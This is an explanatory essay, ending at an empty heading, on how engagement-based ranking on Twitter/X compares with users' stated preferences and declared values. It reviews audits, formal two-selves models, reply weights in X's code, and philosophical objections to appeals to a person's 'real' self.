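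Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in any feed. The newest-first list shows how much anger comes from the accounts users chose to follow, and the difference between it and the ranked list shows how much the ranking added.

On average, two or three posts appeared in both lists, so each person judged about eighteen different posts, shown in random order. For each one, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also said which way it leaned, how it made them feel about people on the left and right, and whether its author was hostile to the other side. They then gave their stated preference by answering yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" that one when they used Twitter.

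That question comes closer than a click to measuring second-order desires, because it is about what people want their feed to be like in general. People received $10 for completing the survey, which took about half an hour. They could take part once in each of four rounds, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. This matters because, with 26 outcomes to test, they could otherwise easily have reported only the striking ones.

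### Angrier posts, and little gain in satisfaction

The table shows how much the recommended feed differed from the newest-first feed in standard deviations, which measure how much newest-first feeds varied between users. A positive number means the recommended feed had more of the thing measured.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
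| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author hostile to the other political side | +0.24 | from 37% to 44% of posts |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In an earlier version of the study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the share of posts whose author seemed at all angry was 18 per cent in the newest-first feed and 26 per cent in the recommended one. The share that made the reader at all angry rose from 15 to 20 per cent. The recommended feed also made readers slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Because companies test whether their rankings bring people back, the researchers had expected the recommended feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions they measured, but all four increased.

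The differences in satisfaction are small. Across all posts, users wanted 65 per cent of those the algorithm picked and 63 per cent of those in the newest-first feed. For political posts, the share they wanted fell from 60 per cent in the newest-first feed to 56 per cent in the recommended one, still a majority, while the share they did not want rose from 16 to 22 per cent. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the recommended feed, so the ranking succeeded by that measure, even though users wanted its posts only slightly more often overall and its political posts less often.

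Some users may have objected to the opinions in the recommended political posts as much as to the anger. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and for them the recommended feed raised the right-leaning share of political posts from 8 to 16 per cent. For right-leaning users, the left-leaning share was 21 per cent in both feeds.

Readers are also imperfect judges of an author's mood, especially when they dislike the author's politics. Milli and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, a language model, answer the same questions about the posts, and the results were in the same direction. A bigger weakness is that the sample was younger (53 per cent were under 35, against 33 per cent) and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in a 2020 national survey. The audit also measured reactions to single posts at one moment. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, by Guess and others,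 found that changing the ranking had no significant effect over up to three months on how hostile users felt towards the other political side. But that experiment couldn't detect whether authors had learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewarded them.

### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then built feeds based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's eighteen or so posts 1 for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they took half a point off any post hostile to the other political side. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feeds.

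| Difference from newest-first feed | Twitter's ranking | Ranked by stated preference | Same, with hostile posts marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Author hostile to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large rise in satisfaction is mostly a product of the method, because the researchers picked the posts using the same answers they then used to measure satisfaction. A real service would have to predict the answers for posts nobody had rated, and the predictions platforms have described are weak. The fall in anger and hostility is more informative because the method didn't guarantee it. People evidently wanted fewer angry posts than Twitter was showing them.

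However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents barely changed, making up 34 per cent of political posts in Twitter's ranking and 33 per cent in the feed ranked by stated preference. Of the three feeds, the stated-preference feed had the highest share of political posts from the reader's own side and the lowest from the other. It was calmer but closer to an echo chamber, where people mostly hear opinions they already hold.

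The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the researchers had few posts to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of those for engagement. People might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. A company with millions of posts could look for these.

The variant that penalised hostile posts halved attacks on the reader's opponents, to 17 per cent of political posts, without raising the share of posts from the reader's own side, and it satisfied people's stated preferences just as well. This was possible because readers could give only three answers about each post, so many posts tied. A wanted post that was hostile scored 0.5, still above one the reader was indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of posts that had received the same answer. People said yes to more than six posts in ten, or about eleven of their eighteen, so many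 had more wanted posts than the feed had room for. The researchers chose to break these ties in favour of less hostile posts.

That choice seems reasonable, and it's hard to call it paternalism when users lose nothing they asked for. But the researchers made it, adding their own view of what is good for political debate to users' answers about what they wanted to see. Another team could have broken the ties by accuracy, novelty or advertising revenue, and claimed just as truthfully to be following users' stated preferences.

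### How good a standard is stated preference?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because people adjust their answers to please or impress others. The audit gives some reason to think that participants weren't mainly trying to look good, because then they would presumably have objected to attacks on their opponents too.

Ranking by stated preference also doesn't reliably reduce in-group bias. Milli and colleagues contrast their Twitter result with a Facebook study by Agan and others, which defined in-groups by race or religion. On Facebook, ranking by engagement increased the share of posts from the user's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. On Twitter, where the groups were political, the pattern was reversed. This may be because many people see favouring their own race as a bias they would like to correct, but see favouring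 their own party as a considered opinion. In that case, asking people to reflect will make a feed less partisan only if they think partisanship is a fault.

Other studies have asked people what they want in different ways. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults in the United States build news feeds for imagined users based on stated values, and concludes that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Building a feed for an imaginary person removes temptation from the task, so the method is good for learning what people approve of but not what they would put up with every day. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's declared values instead of their opinions of particular posts.

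None of these researchers wants to stop using behaviour data. Milli and colleagues argue for giving stated preferences more influence alongside engagement, and some evidence suggests this need not reduce engagement much. They cite an experiment by Piccardi and others on X, in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts.

### Two selves and one log

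People keep engaging with posts they say they don't want partly because quick reactions dominate the data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points out that fast, emotional responses are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a program trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from them.

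Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Raghavan have turned this idea into a mathematical model. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Like the host, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them.

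The model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, after estimating what a typical visit will be worth. Once the visit has begun, the impulsive self reacts first to every post. If a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Only when a post doesn't appeal to it does the reflective self get a chance to stop. Four numbers describe what happens:

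- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would have been worth away from the platform.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two stretches. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the two stretches gives:

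Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Worth of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform sees only the length. The following invented numbers, with W set at 1, show how little that reveals.

| | Salad | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a post while interested (*v*) | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of still wanting more (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being hooked (*p*) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Posts the reflective self wanted | 5 | 2 |
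| Posts after it had had enough | 0 | 3 |
| **Length of visit** | **5** | **5** |
| **Worth of visit** | **+5** | **−1** |

Both kinds of content produce visits of five posts, so a platform that measures engagement would rate them equally. But the salad visit is worth 5 × (2 − 1) = 5, while the chips visit is worth 2 × (2 − 1) − 3 × 1 = −1.

A reflective self that expected to lose by the visit would not open the app, so the chips visit can happen only if something bypasses that decision, such as a friend sending a link or another site embedding the video. No bypass would be needed if each post in the chips feed were worth 2.6 instead of 2. The visit would then be worth 0.2, so the user would come willingly, stay for the same five posts and get almost nothing out of it.

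### When more engagement is good news

Suppose a platform starts with the salad feed and keeps increasing its moreishness, changing nothing else. As *p* rises from 0 to five-sixths, the average visit doubles from 5 posts to 10, and its worth falls from 5 to 0. Beyond that, visits become worse than staying away, and the user quits. Staff would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that whenever moreishness is all a platform can change, the feed that maximises engagement is worth exactly nothing to its users.

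Moreish posts can also be better posts, though, and then a moderate amount of moreishness is good for the user. Suppose a post's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. The best feed for the user then has a *p* of about 0.55, which gives a visit of 6.2 posts worth about 6.5, better than the plain salad. A platform optimising for engagement would raise *p* to about 0.90, where visits last 14.5 posts and are again worth nothing. Increasing engagement therefore helps the user up to a point, but the platform can't tell from the length of visits where that point is.

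According to one of the main theorems, whenever the most engaging content differs from the most worthwhile, the engaging content either hooks people more or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per post. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. This case doesn't require an impulsive self, since even a perfectly disciplined person who needs to fix a tap will watch an eight-part series if that is what the platform offers.

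Another theorem gives conditions under which engagement is safe to maximise. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, users lose little. More exactly, suppose that *p* never exceeds α and that average values all lie within β of some figure v₀. The loss is then at most:

2β × (length of the visit with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and the best visit is five posts long, the loss is at most about 0.6 on a visit worth around 5. These conditions may hold for a library of reference articles, but they are less likely to hold for a feed that mixes news, friends' photographs and funny videos.

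A platform can't tell from the length of visits alone which kind of content it has, but it could also ask people after a visit how worthwhile it was. The model predicts that beyond a certain length, longer visits are worth more if posts interest people more than they hook them (*q* is greater than *p*), and worth less if the reverse is true. This is because a very long visit is most likely driven by whichever self tends to last longer. A company could therefore use a modest number of survey answers to judge how far to trust its much larger stock of behaviour data.

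The platform could also count how many people visit at all, since long visits by fewer and fewer people suggest that those who stay are hooked rather than interested. Or it could insert a reminder to take a break, which interested users will scroll past but which gives hooked users a chance to leave. If many people leave at the reminder, they were probably staying against their better judgement.

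The Twitter audit is consistent with this model but doesn't confirm it, because people can also engage deliberately, without any lapse of self-control, with posts they don't want. Someone may reply to a false claim about vaccines after careful thought, because they feel it is their duty. The reply brings them more such posts, and when the researchers ask, they say they don't want them. The audit recorded which posts people wanted, but it can't show whether they engaged with a post on impulse or on principle.

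### Training the feed against one's own impulses

Users who know how a feed works could try to steer it by skipping what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, and their impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm starts with a description of how each type of user behaves, and infers a user's type from what they engage with.

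Take two kinds of item. The tempting kind holds everyone's attention for longer, but a particular user gets more out of the other kind. Let the rewards be 8 for a tempting item and 10 for a better one. If the user always accepts what is offered, the algorithm has no reason to stop offering temptation. If the user refuses a tempting item, they lose 8 now, and the algorithm switches to the better kind, which brings 2 more each time. It takes four further items to make up the loss. The refusal is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five items ahead, counting the refused one. In general, the user must look further ahead than:

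(reward of better item) / (reward of better item − reward of tempting item)

Shirali proves that this threshold applies when other users' tastes lead the algorithm to choose the tempting kind of content by default. Users who look far enough ahead accept a fixed, one-time loss and then get the feed they want. The others go along with the algorithm, and their losses keep growing.

The closer the two kinds of item are in value, the further ahead the user must look, and the increase is steep. With rewards of 9.5 and 10, the user must look twenty items ahead, though less is at stake because each tempting item is only half a point worse. Cases with a moderate gap are probably more worrying, because the loss is noticeable and the user must still look further ahead than a tired person does.

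A button for showing disinterest can help users. Suppose pressing it is a nuisance that loses the user 1 point, and tempting items hold people for twice as long as better ones. With rewards of 8 and 10, the foresight needed falls from 5 items to 3.5. The algorithm can use the click to identify the type of user, so the user can still watch some of the tempting items instead of refusing them all. The signal works because someone who really wanted the tempting items would have no reason to give up the point.

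"Not interested" buttons on real services are roughly of this kind. But the result assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their strategy perfectly. Neither assumption is safe. Facebook's algorithm, for example, misread users who clicked "angry" to see less of something. Even if both assumptions held, users would have to work to make themselves understood, and a company could spare them some of that effort by asking them what they want.

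### Does the reflective self deserve to win?

Every conclusion about worth in the two-selves model depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as a person's "actual" ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan acknowledge that one could instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Their choice is a premise that none of the model's theorems supports.

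There is a good case for ranking posts by what users say they want on reflection. When people reflect, they consider the whole visit and what else they could be doing, whereas on impulse they consider only the next post. People also try to restrain their own impulses, for example by setting limits on their phone use, and it would be odd for a company to favour the impulses they are trying to restrain.

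But the premise gives no weight to pleasure that the reflective self doesn't endorse. In the chips example, the user sees three posts after the reflective self has had enough, and the model counts each as a loss of 1. If each of those posts also gave the impulsive self enjoyment worth 0.5, and that enjoyment counted, the visit would be worth +0.5 instead of −1. Whether the visit was good for the user then depends on how much guilty pleasures count, which data about visits can't settle. *v* already includes any enjoyment the reflective self approves of, but that leaves the reflective self as the only judge of which enjoyments matter, and some people are too hard on themselves.

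It's also unclear how anyone would find out what the reflective self wants. Survey answers aren't necessarily reflective. Participants in the audit judged about eighteen posts in half an hour, answering several questions about each, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may have affected the results. A person can also have more than one considered view. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working, when a favourite singer would be distracting, but wants to hear that singer for hours in the evening. Both wishes are reflective, so a service that recorded the daytime answer as what this person "really" wants would play the wrong music in the evening.

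The audit suggests that asking users to reflect on what they want may not make feeds better for everybody. When people said which posts they wanted, they kept the attacks on their opponents. If users' considered preferences are the ones that count, this one counts too, and a company that overrides it can't claim to be giving users what they truly want. The company may still have good reason to override it, since the people under attack also have an interest in what the feed spreads. But ranking by each user's own stated preferences takes no account of that interest.

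## X's feed, users' declared values, and who may say what they really care about

A person's opinion of individual posts reveals little about what matters to them in life. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues instead compared the values that X users say matter to them with the values expressed in the posts that X promotes in its recommended feed, "For You". On average, X tended to promote the values its users ranked low.

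In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said that the values people hold, "what we really care about", should be as informative to platforms as engagement is. The study can show whether a feed matches a questionnaire, but not whether the questionnaire captures what people really care about. Philosophers and economists have long disputed that question and who is entitled to answer it.

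### Comparing a feed with a questionnaire

Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, shortly before the presidential election. They matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about their values and installed a browser extension that collected both their recommended feed and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they followed.

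The values come from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines them as goals that matter to people across situations and guide their lives. His current list has 19 values, arranged in a circle and divided into four groups. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, are compatible, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

| Group | Values | Effect on a post's chance of promotion |
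|---|---|---|
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people, face (one's public image), humility | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, resources (wealth) | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, tolerance, concern for everyone, preservation of nature | −0.054 |

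Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups, so their place in the table is partly a matter of convenience.

The researchers measured which values made the ranking algorithm more likely to recommend a post from an account the user followed. Conformity to rules, societal security and tradition raised a post's chances most, while caring and dependability lowered them most. The first three are classed as "conservation" values, which differ from political conservatism. For example, a post demanding gun control to keep schools safe can express societal security.

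Under this method, X isn't held responsible for what users chose to follow. The method also leaves out the posts from strangers that X adds to the recommended feed, and those posts may annoy people most.

### What people follow and what X promotes

The researchers then asked whether the promoted values suited the people who saw them. For each user, they compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by how much X promoted them. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

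An invented example with five values illustrates the results. With five values and no ties, the correlation is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank.

| Value | Importance to the user | Frequency in followed accounts' posts | Promotion by the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1st | 4th | 5th |
| Tolerance | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Achievement | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Security | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
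| Tradition | 5th | 5th | 3rd |
| **Correlation with the user's order** | | **+0.3** | **−0.2** |

For followed accounts, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, and 1 − 14/20 is 0.3. For the feed's promotions they add up to 24, which gives −0.2. Both are weak correlations, close to the study's figures. The feed in the example ranks what this user cares about most last, but it ranks tolerance and security where the user does.

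| Correlation with users' declared values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The first row gives the whole-sample correlation with what the feed promoted, −0.15, because the parties did not differ. In a preregistered replication, Epstein and colleagues found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the party gap appeared again, but the sign for Republicans changed. The safer conclusion is that what X promoted conflicted with Democrats' values and had little relation to Republicans'.

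Users of both parties also overestimated how well the feed matched their values. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a feed by asking its users whether it is good.

The Stanford article attributes the mismatch to users being more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support this. People, especially Democrats, mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their declared values. The only exception was that Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values.

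### The outsized weight of rare acts

Replies made up just 6.8 per cent of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies still influence what the feed shows. A Democrat, for example, might see a post that offends their values and answer it angrily. The program would count the reply as interest and show more posts like it, some of which the user would also answer. Mochon and Schwartz (a different Schwartz) had already described the tendency to engage more with views one opposes, calling it the "confrontation effect".

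For this to work, replies must count heavily. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the code that Twitter released in 2023, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, 27 times as much. A reply that the post's author then responded to had a weight of 75.

Suppose that out of 1,000 acts, 68 are replies and the rest are likes. At the 2023 weights, the replies contribute 68 × 13.5 = 918 points and the likes 932 × 0.5 = 466, so fewer than 7 per cent of the acts produce about two-thirds of the points. At the weight of 5 that X published for replies in August 2026, the replies would still produce 42 per cent. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because some of the other acts were reposts, which count for more than likes. The calculation also assumes that the program's predictions match how often people reply.

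Large weights partly compensate for how rare these acts are, but they also give more influence to the people who perform them. On X, those are the people who reply to posts, and one of the main reasons people reply to strangers is to argue.

People who read posts without liking, reposting or replying have very little influence on how X ranks their feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each second that X expects someone to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score. An expected half-minute of reading therefore adds 0.12, as much as a 2.4 per cent chance of a reply. In the study's records of a single day, only 149 of 1,023 people had left any like, repost or reply on a post with value labels.

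The people who do respond also affect the feeds of those who don't. Antipov reports that, according to a comment in X's code, a reaction mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. A user who never argues can thus see more provocative posts because similar users responded to them. The study by Epstein and colleagues also contains a hint of this. When they counted the likes, reposts and replies that posts had received from everyone on X, the values in the popular posts were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. So a Democrat's feed may partly reflect the tastes of users who lean Republican.

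### How much the study can establish

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 acts with value labels, and 6.8 per cent of these would be about 65 replies, divided between two parties. A correlation of −0.07 from so few replies could easily come out positive in another sample. Epstein and colleagues say the idea needs testing with an experiment and far more data.

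No one outside X knows which weights it used in autumn 2024. The figure of 27 is from 2023, when the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that platforms change their weights often. Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

The explanation for the party gap is also incomplete. According to it, Democrats reply to the many offensive posts on X. But the accounts Democrats followed matched their values as well as the accounts Republicans followed matched theirs, so the offensive posts must have come largely from strangers. The study measured promotion only among followed accounts. The program may have learned from users' quarrels with strangers and applied what it learned to the accounts they followed, but nobody has shown this.

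Epstein was cautious about explaining the partisan gap reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Epstein said there might simply be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats might be quicker to engage with what they oppose. The company may also have made deliberate changes. Commenters on Slashdot argued over research showing that views of X owner Elon Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some took this as proof of a hidden boost, others as the natural result of his being in the news. Outside researchers studying feeds can't easily distinguish these two explanations.

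The amplification figure for each value seems to come from all users' feeds together. If so, the negative correlation means that X generally favours values that many people rank low, such as conformity to rules. It doesn't show that X identified individual users who value caring and gave them less of it.

Experiments can address some of these gaps. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research describes one on Bluesky, a rival network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three ranking algorithms for two months around the 2024 election. The engagement-based algorithm increased political content and moral outrage. Because the researchers decided who got which feed, differences between the users can't explain the result. The experiment supports the general claim that ranking by engagement favours provocation, though it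 doesn't isolate the effect of replies.

On X itself, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others without the company's help. Epstein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that X's feed amplifies conservative content. That fits the party gap, but again doesn't establish whether angry replies are the cause.

### A boost for friends

The strongest support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post on 18 August 2026, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry, and that X knew angry replies brought users more of it. Bier added that in July X had given the reply prediction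 "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

Bier gave no data and didn't say how X recognises ragebait. Engadget's reporter replied that their own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's impression. The "15x" figure is also doubtful, because the bonus in the code X published that August only raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, a factor of four.

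Boosting friends' posts can reduce provocation in a feed without penalising it, because posts compete for places. Suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 5 per cent chance of getting a reply from a certain user and a 2 per cent chance of a like. At weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, it scores 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, which X multiplies by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, leaving about 0.20. A friend's holiday photograph has a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 10 per cent chance of a like, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and ranks below the stranger's post. If the boost raises the reply weight for friends' posts to 20, the photograph scores 0.45 and ranks first.

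The stranger's post still scores 0.20, however. X continues to treat an angry reply as a reason to show similar posts, and has only placed friends' posts above them. A user whose friends post often will notice the difference, but one who follows only politicians and newspapers that don't follow back has no friends' posts to push the provocations down.

Bier had announced the change on 13 July with a different emphasis. In Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier explains that the algorithm had lacked data on which users follow each other, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt more like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". X's staff evidently decided that talking to friends is worth more than arguing with strangers. Facebook made a similar judgement in 2018 when it gave strangers'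 comments less than a third of the points of friends' comments. Most users would probably agree with X's decision, but X seems to have made it without surveying anyone's values.

Mick found that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to its description of the reply label, X will not count predicted replies when ranking a post with that label. Outsiders can't confirm that the rule is active because the final switch isn't in the public code, but if it is, X now uses a program to decide which invitations to talk are sincere.

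### Nineteen values and a machine to spot them

Instead of adjusting the weights by hand, X could use users' declared values as the standard. Researchers, rather than X's staff, would then make several of the choices, beginning with which values to list.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whose Values?* how Schwartz developed his theory of values. The original 1992 version had 10 values, based on a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries completed. A later version, tested on 6,059 people in 10 countries, has 19. The theory treats values as a continuous circle, like a colour wheel, so the number of values depends on where one divides it.

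This is a respectable basis for comparing people across cultures, which is what Schwartz wanted, but choosing posts is a different task. The list omits humour and has nothing that corresponds directly to accuracy, which many people would name first if asked what they want from news. *Whose Values?* mentions other lists that researchers could have used, and X's feed might have looked better or worse with one of them.

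Someone also has to decide which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?*, 1,079 people each rated the values in 30 posts from X on a scale from 0 to 6. Although they had first completed a training exercise on what the values mean, they agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20 between two people's ratings of a post. One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone agreed that it expressed concern for others and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

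The researchers then trained a language model, GPT-4o, on the posts where raters agreed most. Its ratings correlated with those of individual people at 0.29, up from 0.17 before training. The researchers also used answers to 25 extra questions to adjust the labels to each person's way of reading, which raised the correlation to 0.33. People therefore agreed with the adjusted labels more than they agreed with one another. The measure is harsh, because when most values score zero, a small change can upset the whole order. Even so, at 0.33, users would still read many posts differently from the model.

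For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, raters were also more likely to see the value in a post if they held it more strongly themselves. The main study used labels adjusted to each person, so its figure of +0.30 for followed accounts may be somewhat too high. If an ambitious person tends to see achievement in posts, the accounts they follow will appear to share their values whatever those accounts post. The comparison between promoted and unpromoted posts is safer because the same reader's habits affect both.

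The scale starts at 0 and has no negative end, so a post that mocks tradition has no obvious place on it. A rater could give it 0 because it opposes tradition or 5 because tradition is its whole subject. The researchers also dropped 37 per cent of candidate posts because another model judged them too hard to understand, which probably removed many in-jokes and fragments of conversation. A label for caring doesn't record whether the post is true or whether a close friend wrote it.

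### Is an answer truer than an act?

Valuing something in life is also different from wanting to read posts that express it. A nurse may rank caring first and use X to follow football. Someone who puts tradition last may want to know what traditionalists think, and someone who cares about everyone's welfare may follow a war through posts full of cruelty. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see posts like those they were shown, whereas Epstein and colleagues infer a mismatch from broad aims. A feed could therefore correlate negatively with a person's values and still contain what that person wants to read.

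People's behaviour on X can correct flattering answers they give about themselves in a questionnaire, because acting takes some effort, even if it is only a tap. An angry reply may even put a person's declared values into practice, as when someone who believes in equality contradicts racists.

One argument for using declared values is that people fill in a questionnaire when nobody is provoking them. Epstein told 404 Media that the advantage of values is that people pause and think before the feed influences them. Some experimental evidence favours this view. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed them more. Afterwards, though, they did not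 feel that their time had been as well spent or that they were better off, and they were less inclined to pay for the service or use it again.

That result suggests that companies can lose customers by serving only what people want in the moment. It doesn't settle which preference is the true one. Enjoyment is a benefit, and a designer who ignores it because people later disapprove has also favoured one preference over the other.

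In Epstein and colleagues' data, most actions didn't conflict with users' survey answers. Likes and reposts matched people's declared values about as well as the accounts they followed did, or better. Replies were the exception, and X gave them a large weight. X could therefore bring its feed closer to users' values by giving replies less weight, without giving anyone a questionnaire. The survey would be useful for finding out which actions mislead, but X wouldn't need to use it in the ranking after that. This is a much smaller change than ranking posts by a machine's estimate of each user's values, and it requires no theory about who the user really is.

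### Speaking for someone's real self

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning about such theories in his 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He saw the appeal of the old idea that freedom is self-mastery, in which reason governs impulse. But he argued that if each person has a higher, rational self and a lower one, somebody else can claim to know what the higher self wants. Rulers may then disregard what people say they want and coerce them "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

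Berlin distinguished ordinary paternalism, which forces people to do something for their own good and may occasionally benefit them, from the claim that they aren't being forced at all, because deep down they have willed it. Someone who admits to overriding a person's wish can be asked for reasons, but someone who claims to be carrying out the person's real wish can dismiss any objection as coming from the lower self.

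Bernstein's proposal is very different from this, because X can't imprison anybody, participants stated their own values, and Bernstein wants those values to inform platforms alongside engagement. Berlin's warning has little force against a company that takes users at their word, but it applies once somebody attributes values to users that they didn't state. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, ranking by stated preference made echo chambers worse. Asked about that danger, Epstein speculated that many people do care about seeing diverse content, but conceded that "maybe that isn't a particular value on my 19-dimensional wheel" and admitted to having no data for this. Bernstein, similarly, wants feeds to "mend social disagreements", which no participant had requested in the questionnaire.

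Both aims are good. Other people have to live with the results of a divided public, which is reason enough to want feeds that don't inflame those divisions. But this is a reason to limit what each user gets, and describing the limited feed as what users really care about would hide the limit. X's "For You" label is similarly misleading when the feed shows people more of what made them furious.

### Is there a purified preference underneath?

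Berlin worried about the abuse of the idea of a real self, but Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that there is a real self to be found. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticise a common method in behavioural economics. Economists who use it accept that people's choices are inconsistent and blame errors such as inattention or weak will. They then try to work out what a person would have chosen without those errors, and treat this "purified" preference as the measure of that person's welfare.

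Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this method assumes a rational agent inside each human being, with consistent preferences that faulty psychology keeps it from acting on. Psychologists have found no such agent. Removing errors also does not guarantee consistent preferences. A diner with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control might still want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The diner has made no mistake in reasoning, so removing errors cannot reveal whether they "really" prefer cake.

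A user of X who ranks caring first among their values on a quiet afternoon and picks fights at midnight may have no settled order of priorities that explains both. If so, it is wrong to describe the midnight replies as noise around a true preference for kindness. The argument also counts against the two-selves model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which the reflective self holds the user's actual preferences.

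The objection does not justify relying on clicks instead, because behaviour that varies with the setting reveals a fixed preference no better than a questionnaire does. Nor does it apply to the many cases in which people complain about their own conduct. If a user tells X that they want to stop getting into arguments, X can act on that request without assuming that the user has an inner rational agent.

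### Better off by whose judgement?

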